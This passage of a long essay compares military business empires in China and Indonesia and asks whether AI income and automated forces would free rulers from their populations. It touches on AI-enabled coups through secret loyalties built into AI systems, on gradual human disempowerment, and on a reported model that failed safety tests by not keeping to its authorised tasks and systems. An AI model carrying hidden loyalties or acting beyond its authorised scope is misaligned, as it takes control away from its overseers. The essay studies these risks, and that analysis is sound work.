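The government never published a full list of the businesses and their values, so outsiders could not tell how much of the difference came from definitions, sales or concealment. Many of the businesses were tiny. In 2001, the armed forces' cooperatives had 1,194 businesses, which paid about 21 billion rupiah ($2.1 million) in dividends, an average of less than $2,000 each.

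The delay gave the army time to sell what it wanted. In 2005 it sold its stake in Bank Artha Graha for $12.1 million. Rumours also persisted that officers were moving company assets to private allies before the state could take them.

The decree of October 2009 promised a takeover but applied it only to companies that the armed forces owned directly. Human Rights Watch's *Unkept Promise* (2010) reports that government representatives admitted that no such companies had existed for years. Foundations and cooperatives could keep their businesses if they followed existing rules, such as one limiting a foundation's business holdings to 25 percent of its assets. The oversight team had no deadline. A two-star general chaired it, and the armed forces held four of its nine seats.

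The army argued that the foundations were private and that the cooperatives belonged to their members. This was legally correct, but the government had provided money to start the foundations, and a retired general, Agus Widjojo, said in 2006 that the military command felt it owned them.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges some improvements, such as the rules that foundations and cooperatives needed the defence minister's approval to sell assets and that income from leasing state property had to go to the treasury. But Human Rights Watch concludes that the government gained at best some oversight of the businesses, not ownership. The decree also did not address illegal logging, extortion or the money that companies paid soldiers for protection.

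### Soldiers in farming and state companies since 2025

Prabowo Subianto, a former general once married to Suharto's daughter, became president in October 2024. On 20 March 2025, parliament unanimously approved changes to the armed forces law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2025). The changes let serving officers hold posts in 14 civilian institutions, up from 10, according to JURIST's *Indonesia expands military role in civilian affairs amid protests* (2025). They also gave the armed forces new tasks, including helping local governments and protecting strategic infrastructure, according to Antara's *Indonesia's TNI law revised*.

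An earlier proposal would have removed the ban on soldiers doing business, according to Jakarta Globe (2025). The ban appears to have survived, since the main changes parliament adopted concerned the army's tasks, civilian posts and retirement ages. Stratsea's *Contrarian View* (2025) argues that fears that the army will regain the political role it had under Suharto are overblown, because the new posts are limited in number and scope and lawmakers partly accommodated their critics.

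The army's economic role has nevertheless grown outside the posts the law lists. In February 2025, the government put a serving general in charge of Bulog, the state food agency, which soldiers also dominated in the 1960s. The army is setting up "territorial development" battalions with their own farming and construction units. *Battalion expansion raises deforestation fears* (Uli, 2026) reports that the government plans to clear more than 900 hectares of forest for these battalions.

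Prabowo also wants to turn millions of hectares of forest over to food, energy and water projects. Earlier schemes mostly failed, and a new one may be failing too. According to The Straits Times' *Indonesia needs to grow more rice, corn and sugar* (2026), workers cleared almost 200 hectares near the village of Kalumpang in 2025, but the land was still unused more than a year later.

The state company Agrinas Palma Nusantara manages oil palm plantations that a task force of soldiers, police and prosecutors has taken from private firms accused of illegally occupying forest land. Okezone's *Pesan Wakil Kepala BP BUMN ke Agrinas Palma, Ingatkan Tata Kelola Perusahaan* (2026) reports that a retired lieutenant general chairs the company and that other retired officers work there. In October 2026, the company was exploring a 200,000-hectare palm oil project with Pakistan's Fauji Foundation, according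 to Khalisha's *Agrinas Palma, Pakistani firm explore 200,000-ha palm oil project* (2026).

Agrinas Palma belongs to the state, not the army, so it is not a military business. Its jobs for retired officers fit Siddiqa's definition of Milbus but not Mani's narrower category. These jobs give the army less independence than its foundations did under Suharto, because the government can replace the company's managers.

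### Which conditions mattered?

Party control of the army is the most obvious difference between China and Indonesia. Jiang commanded China's army through the party and could send civilian officials to take over its companies. In Indonesia, the defence ministry was supposed to supervise the reform, but it was largely staffed by military officers. Party control cannot be essential, however, because Argentina's elected government also sold many military companies in the 1990s, after a lost war and criminal trials had discredited the army. Even in China, party control did not guarantee obedience, as the army expected payment and many local units hid their firms.

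Money to replace lost business income helped win over China's senior commanders. In Indonesia, a lack of money was a weak excuse for delay. The military's foundations and cooperatives made a profit of 268 billion rupiah ($28.5 million) in 2007, which a rise of less than 1 percent in the military budget would have replaced. Replacing protection money and illegal income would have cost more, though nobody knows how much. Indonesia's army had kept its businesses in the 1970s, even when oil revenue paid for a larger budget. Human Rights Watch found that the businesses mostly benefited officers, who could not count on receiving the same sums through an official budget.

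A full inventory was not essential at the start. China could take the conglomerates without one because everyone knew which they were, while Indonesia made several inventories and took over almost nothing. A published list would have been more useful later, when parliament and journalists wanted to check whether businesses had closed or only changed owners.

Outside pressure led governments to promise transfers of military businesses more readily than to carry them out. Public anger after Suharto's fall helped bring about Law 34, but it could not make a president implement the law. In Egypt, IMF loan conditions had led to the sale of only 10 percent of one military fuel-station company by late 2026. China faced no comparable demand from foreign lenders. Its government was under pressure from lost customs revenue and from civilian firms that could not compete, and it had its own reasons to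 act on both.

Prosecution made it riskier for Chinese officers to keep a forbidden business. Investigators from outside the army pursued its officers for the first time, and by 2001 at least 23 company executives with the rank of major general or higher had fled abroad. But even the Yuanhua smuggling case, which led to more than 300 arrests of local officials, produced few public charges against soldiers. Indonesia hardly tried to enforce its ban on military business. After it renewed the ban in 1997, enforcement reportedly ended with 34 soldiers in trouble for moonlighting as nightclub guards.

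The threat of prosecution can also provoke a coup, as it may have done in Sudan in 2021. Two cases are too few to establish exactly which conditions are necessary, but a government's ability to enforce its orders seems to matter more than a complete list of the army's businesses or a generous military budget.

### Did divestment make the armies weaker?

China's army was under the party's control before it lost its companies. The South China Morning Post reports that Jiang saw the business empire as a potential threat to his power and was especially worried about Admiral Liu Huaqing, one of the country's top officers. But Liu had retired from the party's highest committee in 1997, a year before the order, and no soldier replaced him.

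Divestment still increased the party's control over local units, which now had to get more of their money from the budget. The army kept some influence over that budget, as the increases after the embassy bombing show. Mulvenon also thought the disputes over compensation and corruption made officers more wary of civilian leaders.

Indonesia's army had already lost much of its power when parliament passed Law 34 to take away its businesses, and parliament still mostly failed. Suharto had fallen in 1998, the police had become a separate force in 1999, and the army's reserved seats in parliament ended in 2004. The army's companies were also much weaker after the financial crisis.

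The army's political role has grown again since 2025, but probably not because of its companies, whose recorded profits were already small in 2007. Soldiers owe their new posts to parliament and to the president, a former general.

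## Would income from AI free a ruler in the same way?

Rulers with income from oil, gold or army companies have still depended on other people, if only on miners and soldiers. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce that dependence further. AI income is revenue from goods and services that AI systems produce with little human labour, and no regime relies on it yet. A ruler with enough AI income could do without most taxpayers. If AI systems also ran his offices and fought for him, he could do without most officials and soldiers too.

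### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies with sufficiently capable AI would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. It compares such states with countries that neglect their citizens because the government's money comes from natural resources.

The argument starts with office jobs. In its example, an AI system in 2030 works 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than a junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee. A company would first stop hiring beginners. After a recession or a bad quarter, it would lay off its junior staff, then repeat this at higher levels as the systems improve. Firms that kept their staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI.

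Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down, and that robots for physical work are further away. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise suggests that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. A ruler might therefore be able to replace his tax inspectors long before his builders, miners and infantry.

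Automating many tasks does not necessarily put people out of work. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), tasks move from people to machines, but everyone still has a job. Drago and Laine, however, cite modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero. If that share falls sharply and then levels off, wages drop and later recover. The effect on wages therefore depends largely on whether automation continues, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted.

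*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what near-complete automation would do to governments. Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, so governments have had a strong interest in a productive population.

Suppose, with invented figures, that workers in a country earn 60 and owners of capital 40, and the government taxes both at 30 percent. It collects 18 from workers and 12 from owners. AI then triples total income to 300, but workers earn only 20 of it. The government now collects 6 from workers and 84 from owners. If every worker refused to pay, the government would lose about 7 percent of its revenue, compared with 60 percent before.

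The same government could replace the 40 that workers lost in wages and still have 50 left, more than the 30 it started with. It could support people far more easily than before, but it would have less need to do so.

### Offices and armies without people

Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people in their security forces, and those people can refuse an order or let the government fall. AI systems do not take bribes or build up power of their own, if their owners can control them.

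Armed machines that a ruler controlled directly would be more useful to a coup regime than to most governments, because the greatest danger to such a regime often comes from its own officers. Mubarak, for example, could not be sure in 2011 that conscripts would fire on protesters. He would not have had that problem with such machines.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the seizure of power. Plotters have always needed enough soldiers and officials to cooperate. The paper describes three ways around this: a leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others go on to use, or a small group could keep much more capable AI for itself. Plotters in such a coup would not need AI income beforehand, because they could take the state first and its revenue afterwards, as Myanmar's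 generals did with the gas money in 2021.

Von Knebel (2026) concludes in *Tearing at the Seams?* that the automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracies most, with military automation as a contributing factor. For coup regimes, military automation may well matter more than the other two, because all of these regimes have depended on soldiers and few ever depended on the consent of taxpayers.

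### AI income beside oil, companies and gold

| Source of income | Who provides the revenue | Who does the work | Who provides the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Mostly buyers abroad | A small workforce in the oil fields; citizens or foreigners everywhere else | Paid soldiers |
| Army companies | Mostly customers and the treasury at home | Many civilian employees, and sometimes conscripts | The army that owns the companies |
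| Gold in Sudan | Buyers abroad | More than a million miners, plus traders and smugglers | Fighters from the communities that commanders pay |
| AI today | Customers of private companies | Engineers in the AI companies; people in most other jobs | Human soldiers, with some automated weapons |
| AI if the whole argument holds | A few very profitable companies, or the state itself | Mostly machines | Mostly machines |

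As a source of revenue alone, AI would be much like oil. Both can bring in a great deal of money with few workers, and both leave a ruler heavily dependent on the people who keep the money coming. But a ruler with oil money still needs people to run hospitals and guard the palace. Gulf rulers had to hire foreign workers, and the shah of Iran's army did not save him. A ruler with the AI that Drago and Laine describe could use it both to earn money and to replace the people he would otherwise have paid.

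If robots lag far behind office software, however, the ruler's ministries would be automated but his soldiers would still be human. He would then have much the same trouble with his officers as oil-funded rulers have with theirs.

Geography also limits income from oil and gas. Myanmar's gas, for example, brings in too little per person to buy public acceptance. A country without natural resources could in principle earn much more from AI, but only if it owns the AI.

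### Who would collect the money?

AI income today belongs mainly to private companies, which is a serious objection to treating it as a ruler's own revenue. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, the political scientist Lucan Way argues that autocracy is more likely when the state holds a country's economic resources, and democracy is more feasible when they are spread outside it. People who depend on the state for a job or benefits risk more by opposing it. Income that goes to three or four AI companies would be outside the state but still concentrated.

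A ruler who lived on taxes from those companies would depend on a few very large taxpayers instead of millions of small ones. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, the companies could bargain hard if they could move their business abroad. Ordinary people would gain from that bargain only if the companies wanted something on their behalf.

Private ownership may not protect democracy either. Polterovich, Popov and Tonis (2009), in *Instability of Democracy as Resource Curse*, model a country where an oligarch owns the natural resource. A would-be autocrat competes for office with an ordinary politician, partly through the tax rate he would set on the resource's rent. Such an owner has a reason to care who governs, and perhaps to prefer an autocrat who offers him a low rate.

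The ruler could also take control of the companies. Kaire's *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) describes how China's government has promoted AI firms that share Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. One of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees the sector. Kaire suggests that this may create a new elite that owes its success to the leader, who could then rely less on established elites. He adds that nobody knows yet how far this goes. For now, Xi is gaining influence over AI companies, but his government does not live on their profits.

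Influence over an industry does not always bring in money. *Power fragmentation and the resource curse* (Arezki and Rota-Graziosi, 2026) finds that when the minister of mines shares a birthplace or ethnicity with the head of government, the state gives away more revenue in tax breaks and collects less tax overall. A minister for AI who is close to the ruler might also give tax breaks to favoured companies.

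Most coup regimes would have no AI owners to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares the United States, where the owners of AI are based, with Britain and the European Union, which would pay rent to owners abroad, and finds that the two sides need almost opposite policies. Egypt, Myanmar, Pakistan and Sudan would be among the countries that pay. A junta that rents its AI from an American or Chinese company might save on clerks' wages, but it would still need money for the rent, and the company could switch the service off.

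AI might not produce much rent anyway. *How to Count AIs* (2026) leaves open who will receive the gains from automation, and cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's article *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. An AI company earns rent only if its rivals cannot offer the same thing. If many companies sell similar AI systems, competition pushes prices down towards costs, and most of the benefit goes to customers.

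Cheap AI would weaken the part of the argument about revenue but strengthen the part about force. As the price falls, a poor government can afford more surveillance and automated administration. A regime would not need to be rich to benefit, just as the Rapid Support Forces did not need a huge income to equip themselves.

### Would a ruler neglect people he did not need?

The record of oil states gives only a partial answer, both because the statistics are disputed and because countries with similar resource income have had very different outcomes. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea,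 infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, yet one of them spent heavily on public services. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced, since a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to share the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, overlooks this. It lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of both.

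Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, have built a formal model of this choice. In their model the state acts for the owners of capital, and workers may revolt. A successful revolt takes the capital away for good. Automation moves income from workers to owners, which makes revolt more attractive. The state can respond in three ways:

- It can hold automation back, which costs the owners profit.
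- It can tax the owners and pay for public services that workers would lose by revolting.
- It can pay for repression.

Repression costs a fixed share of the country's output, because the state needs a security force however small the protests are. As owners accumulate machines and automation proceeds, public services have to become more generous, so repression becomes cheaper by comparison. The state eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

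The choice between repression and sharing can be close. In one of the paper's numerical examples, repression uses up 65 percent of output and fails 5 percent of the time. Once machines do everything, owners who repress keep 35 percent of output with a 95 percent chance of survival, for an expected income of about 33 percent of output. If they share instead, they give up half of output and have a calculated survival chance of about 62 percent, for an expected income of about 31 percent. They therefore choose repression.

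| Share of output that repression costs | Expected income with repression | Expected income with sharing | What the state chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28.5% | 31% | Sharing |
| 65% | 33% | 31% | Repression |
| 40% | 57% | 31% | Repression |

The numbers in the example are illustrative and don't describe a real country, but the table shows why the price of repression matters so much. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI surveillance to lower that price.

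The model contradicts the simplest version of the intelligence curse, in which people who produce nothing receive nothing. When the threat of revolt is weak enough, the owners keep sharing half of output even after machines do all the work, because sharing costs them less than other ways of staying safe. The workers' ability to revolt protects them, and they would lose that protection too if machines made revolt hopeless.

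In an extension of the model, the country starts as a democracy, and its capitalists come to support a coup as their capital grows. In Pakistan and Myanmar, by contrast, most of the army's business empire came after a coup. The model also leaves out the threat of overthrow by officers, which is the main problem of most coup regimes, because its state has no officers and serves all owners equally.

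Repression could also damage the source of the income. In a model by Gomes (2026), a deeply autocratic government can have rapid AI progress if its surveillance works well. If the government is bad at extracting data from what people do, harsher rule goes together with declining AI technology and lower output.

### Norway and the power to vote

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its government saved much of the money in a fund for the public. Voters in other democracies might insist on something similar for AI. *How to Count AIs* argues more generally that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

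A reader of the version of *The Intelligence Curse* posted on the LessWrong forum objected that Norway and Congo, two common examples of good and bad resource management, differ in too many other ways to prove anything. The criticism is fair, but it applies to both sides, so Congo's poverty and Norway's success prove neither that resource income makes governments neglect people nor that good institutions prevent it.

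Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution would solve the problem, because citizens who live on payments from the state have less power over it than citizens who fund it, and the payments give the state a way to put pressure on those who receive them. Norway's citizens have not been in this position, since most of them still work and pay taxes. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* suggests that mass employment, taxation and warfare gave ordinary people unusual power in the industrial era, though it acknowledges that no single theory explains what caused democracy.

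People under a coup regime cannot count on strong institutions to protect them. In 2021, Sudan's civilian prime minister could not get an audit of the generals' companies, and he would have had no more power to audit any AI they controlled.

### Would the machines obey?

The argument holds only if AI can do almost any job and still does what its owner wants. The LessWrong reader doubted that both would be true, since this seems to assume that progress will stop after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. A system able to run an army might also be able to disobey the ruler who relies on it.

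The ruler could lose control without any rebellion. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to Ming China, where officials drafted decisions and the emperor approved them with a red brush. An official who overrules an AI system and is wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system, so approving the system's decision is always safer. The ruler gradually loses the ability to judge when he should refuse, even though he keeps the right to do so.

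His people would not necessarily benefit. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people in general, including both the ruler and his subjects, could lose power to AI systems. If the objection is correct, AI would be a poor way to secure a dictatorship, but it would be no safer for anyone else.

Rulers might still accept imperfect machines, because human officers also disobey. But unreliability is already a commercial problem. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests found that it did not reliably keep to the tasks and systems it was authorised to work on. OpenAI therefore gave up income from the model, at least for a time.

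### How much of this is true in 2026?

AI has improved faster than Drago and Laine assumed. In April 2025 they cited the research organisation METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The tasks come mostly from software work, so the trend is weak evidence about whether AI could do the work of soldiers or builders.

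The effects on jobs are much smaller so far, but they have appeared where Drago and Laine expected them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) reports that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent below that of their peers in August 2026. It did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy. The first stage of the process that Drago and Laine describe is that companies hire fewer beginners, but in many occupations the process could stop there.

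A few companies earn large incomes from AI, but these would be tiny for a state. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year. In September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at almost $70 billion. Drago and Laine cite an estimate that American workers earn around $18 trillion a year, so the two companies' combined revenue of about $135 billion equals less than 1 percent of the country's wages. Other firms' profits from using AI would add to the total, but they are hard to separate from ordinary profits.

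Even if the US government could take 30 percent of those sales, far more than a tax on profits would yield, it would collect about $40 billion, less than 1 percent of federal revenue. Both companies are based in the United States, and the governments of Egypt, Myanmar, Pakistan and Sudan have no comparable firms to tax. Their rulers still rely on taxes, loans, gas and gold, and still need people to fight for them.

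## What would a ruler living on AI income still depend on?

A ruler who replaced taxes with AI income would still need chips, electricity, a good AI model and customers who pay for it. Foreign companies and governments could withhold most of these, but his own people would have very little to withhold. AI income might free him from his population but leave him more dependent on foreigners than oil would. The Gulf states, which are spending oil money on data centres, already have to meet foreign conditions.

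### Chips

Most advanced AI systems run on chips that American companies design. The largest of these companies, Nvidia, had $107.6 billion in revenue from data centres in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The biggest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of that. Nvidia in turn relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of its chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML. By October, Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion in supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory.

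Nvidia also collects much of the rent from AI. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion that quarter, or 56 percent of its revenue. In the three months to September, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on the same measure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A ruler who seized either company would have gained a lot of revenue but no operating profit.

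A ban on chip sales would hurt a ruler slowly because he could keep using the chips he had. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a ruler who owned the largest one but could buy no more chips would, after two years, have about a tenth of the capacity of the new largest one. His old chips could still run tax offices and monitor his opponents, but customers might leave for better systems, so he would probably lose income before he lost the means of repression.

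He could also try to get around the ban. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Nvidia processors reached China although US law forbade their sale there. He could also rent chips in another country, but the United States is restricting this. Since 16 November, it has required licences for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, according to *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). China makes its own chips, so a ruler might escape American control by relying on the Chinese government instead.

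### The Gulf states' data centres

The Gulf monarchies, though not coup regimes, are the nearest existing case of rulers trying to build an income from AI. So far they are mostly spending money on AI. In October 2026, the head of the Emirati company G42 described AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 plans a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, and expected the first 200 megawatts to operate in 2026.

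Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42's investors include Microsoft and the American firm Silver Lake. In Saudi Arabia, the state's Public Investment Fund backs a similar company, Humain.

Both countries need American permission to import chips. A US rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. If they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep doing so. The rule does not define a US company. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), the condition could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority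 stake. Emirati officials have reportedly indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. That might secure its access to chips, but most of its profits would then belong to foreigners.

The deadline does not apply to Emirati ministries or the armed forces, which can also receive advanced chips without a licence. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that this licence exemption excludes state-owned companies. An army could therefore get chips for its own use, while a company it owned would need separate permission to buy them.

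Saudi Arabia has a weaker guarantee of access to chips. Last year the United States allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. But Saudi access still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

Few coup regimes could match what the Emirates had to offer in return for its better terms. It carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran during the American war there and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

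Even these terms may not last. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, had said they would investigate whether the World Liberty deal influenced the chip approvals. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He gave no details, and only Congress can impose such a tax (ČT24, *Trump chce udržet datová centra v USA, firmám hrozí obřími daněmi*). It could damage Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are helping to build.

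Gulf rulers can also earn AI income without owning data centres. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A ruler could collect dividends from such shares without needing chips, engineers or guards at home, but the United States could freeze the shares, as it froze Myanmar's reserves after the 2021 coup.

### Electricity, sites and guards

The largest AI data centre, which Anthropic and Amazon operate at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, can draw 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The whole Middle East had roughly 1,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in October 2026, with another 2,200 under construction.

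A ruler cannot hide or move a site of this size. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its zones there. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can shift work to other countries fairly easily, but a state that runs its own systems cannot. The state could keep a copy abroad, as Estonia does in Luxembourg, but it would depend on the host government.

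Power-station workers could shut down a data centre almost at once, so even a small strike could cost the ruler a lot of income. To reduce this risk, he could build generators at the site and pay their operators well. He would also need guards, who could do just as much damage.

Officers would find it harder to profit from a seized data centre than from a seized gold mine. Gold is easy to sell, but AI services need customers and a working model, and foreign suppliers could refuse to deal with the new owners. The officers could still threaten to destroy the site unless the ruler paid them more.

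People who live near a data centre in the United States have leverage. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one where they live, according to a Gallup poll cited by ČT24, and there are now more than 500 local moratoriums. Technology companies have responded by promising communities more money and openness, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. This leverage comes from elections and local government. A coup regime could evict residents to clear land for data centres, as Egypt's has done for redevelopment in Cairo.

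### Engineers and models

An AI model loses value if nobody improves it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. A ruler who seized a model but lost its engineers could sell access to it until competitors released better models.

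Skilled engineers can find work abroad, so they resemble the owners of movable wealth whom Bates and Lien expect to get good terms from a ruler. But they may use that advantage only to raise their own pay. The ruler could forbid them to leave, but it is hard to force people to do good research.

A ruler who rented a model would depend on its developer, but he could instead download a freely available one, which nobody can take back. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute counts such models among the sources of growing Gulf autonomy. But competitors can download them too, so they would be more useful to a ruler for administration and surveillance than for income.

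### Paying customers

AI companies' revenue still comes from customers who can stop paying. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage. Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*), or roughly $1.7 billion each. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, who would find it much harder to organise a boycott than five companies would.

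OpenAI's third-quarter revenue works out to $40 billion a year, well below the almost $70 billion that Axios' unnamed sources gave in September. Companies often calculate annual recurring revenue from their latest month, which raises the figure when sales are growing, but that may not explain so large a gap. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year.

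A fall in sales would hurt AI companies quickly because they have to book computing power years ahead. Anthropic's five largest computing deals by stated amount would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once delivered, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. In June, companies were already questioning their AI spending, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Customers could have left, but Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the next quarter, so they mostly stayed.

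A ruler living on AI income still depends on outside customers, because any payments from his own ministries would come from his treasury. If those customers are mainly companies abroad, his population has few purchases to withhold. Households could hurt him by boycotting his products only if they were important customers, as beer drinkers were for Myanmar's army.

### Leverage for foreigners, or for the population?

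The times in the table are rough estimates.

| What the ruler needs | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | What he could do | His population's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and export licences | Chip companies, the US government | Months to years | Stockpile, smuggle, buy from China | None |
| Electricity and sites | Power workers, residents, foreign enemies | Minutes to months | Build generators, keep copies abroad | Some, through strikes and sabotage |
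| Engineers | Engineers, many of them foreign | Months | Raise pay, forbid them to leave | Little |
| A rented model | The developer and its government | Minutes | Use a free model | None |
| Customers | Mostly companies abroad | Days to months | Cut prices, offer long contracts | Only if they are customers |
| Guards | Officers and soldiers | Minutes | Raise pay, create rival units, use armed machines | Some, if conscripts sympathise |

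Foreign leverage over a ruler helps the population only if foreigners use it on the population's behalf. The US rule cites military cooperation, investment and controls on sensitive technology as reasons for treating the Emirates better. American officials judge further applicants by US national security and foreign policy interests. Egypt's foreign lenders pressed for a smaller military economy, but they kept lending even though the army sold off almost none of its businesses.

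### Wide ownership of AI income

The Intelligence Curse argues that no government, company or small group should monopolise advanced AI. One way to spread the income would be to give every citizen shares in AI companies. People would then receive some of the profits even if their wages fell, and a ruler could take the money only by openly seizing their property.

The payments would be small today. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. If about 340 million Americans owned both companies equally, each would hold about $7,800 in shares. A 4 percent return would pay each person about $310 a year, though neither company made an operating profit in the third quarter. People in countries without such companies would get nothing unless foreign owners agreed to share.

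Shareholders may also have little control. Anthropic's seven founders will hold enough voting power after the listing to partly protect them from public investors. Senior officers controlled Myanmar's MEHL even though it had many small shareholders. Citizens who needed money might also sell their shares cheaply, which would concentrate ownership again.

### Taxes and public funds under parliament

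A parliament could instead tax AI companies and put the money in a public fund, as Norway did with its oil revenue. Legislators who answer to voters would decide how to spend it.

A tax on profits would raise little from companies that make losses, and customers might pay much of a tax on sales. Companies could also move to a country with lower taxes. Trump's threatened tax on data centres abroad would discourage them from moving, but such a tax would work only in a country whose companies have a strong reason to stay.

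A large fund would also make the state more attractive to plotters, who could dissolve parliament and take the money. Keeping the fund abroad would make the money harder to take, because the host government could freeze it after a coup. But that government could also put pressure on an elected parliament.

### Audited state contracts

Auditors could check what ministries pay for AI, who owns the suppliers and whether the systems meet the contract's terms. These audits could expose hidden fees like those Egypt's army takes from construction.

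An audit works only if somebody can enforce it, and Sudan's civilian government could not. Governments would probably also exempt AI that police and soldiers use, where abuse would matter most, as Niger's junta did with defence purchases. Auditors who confirm that a price is correct learn little about how officials use the system. Software that a ministry bought to process benefits could help the police find opponents.

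### Limits on any one official's control

A law could require officials from separate institutions to approve important changes to the AI systems that police and soldiers use, and give courts a record of the orders those systems received. It could also bar officials who command security forces from owning AI companies. Tahnoon would violate that ban, since he controls the AI company G42 and is the Emirates' national security adviser.

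Requiring several people to agree is of little use if they all answer to the same man, as the co-signatories of President Obiang's oil account did. Shared control could also delay a response to an attack. The Intelligence Curse argues that states adopt arrangements that help them compete with one another, sometimes at their citizens' expense. A government that feared a faster rival might therefore abandon shared control, even if nobody in it was planning a coup.
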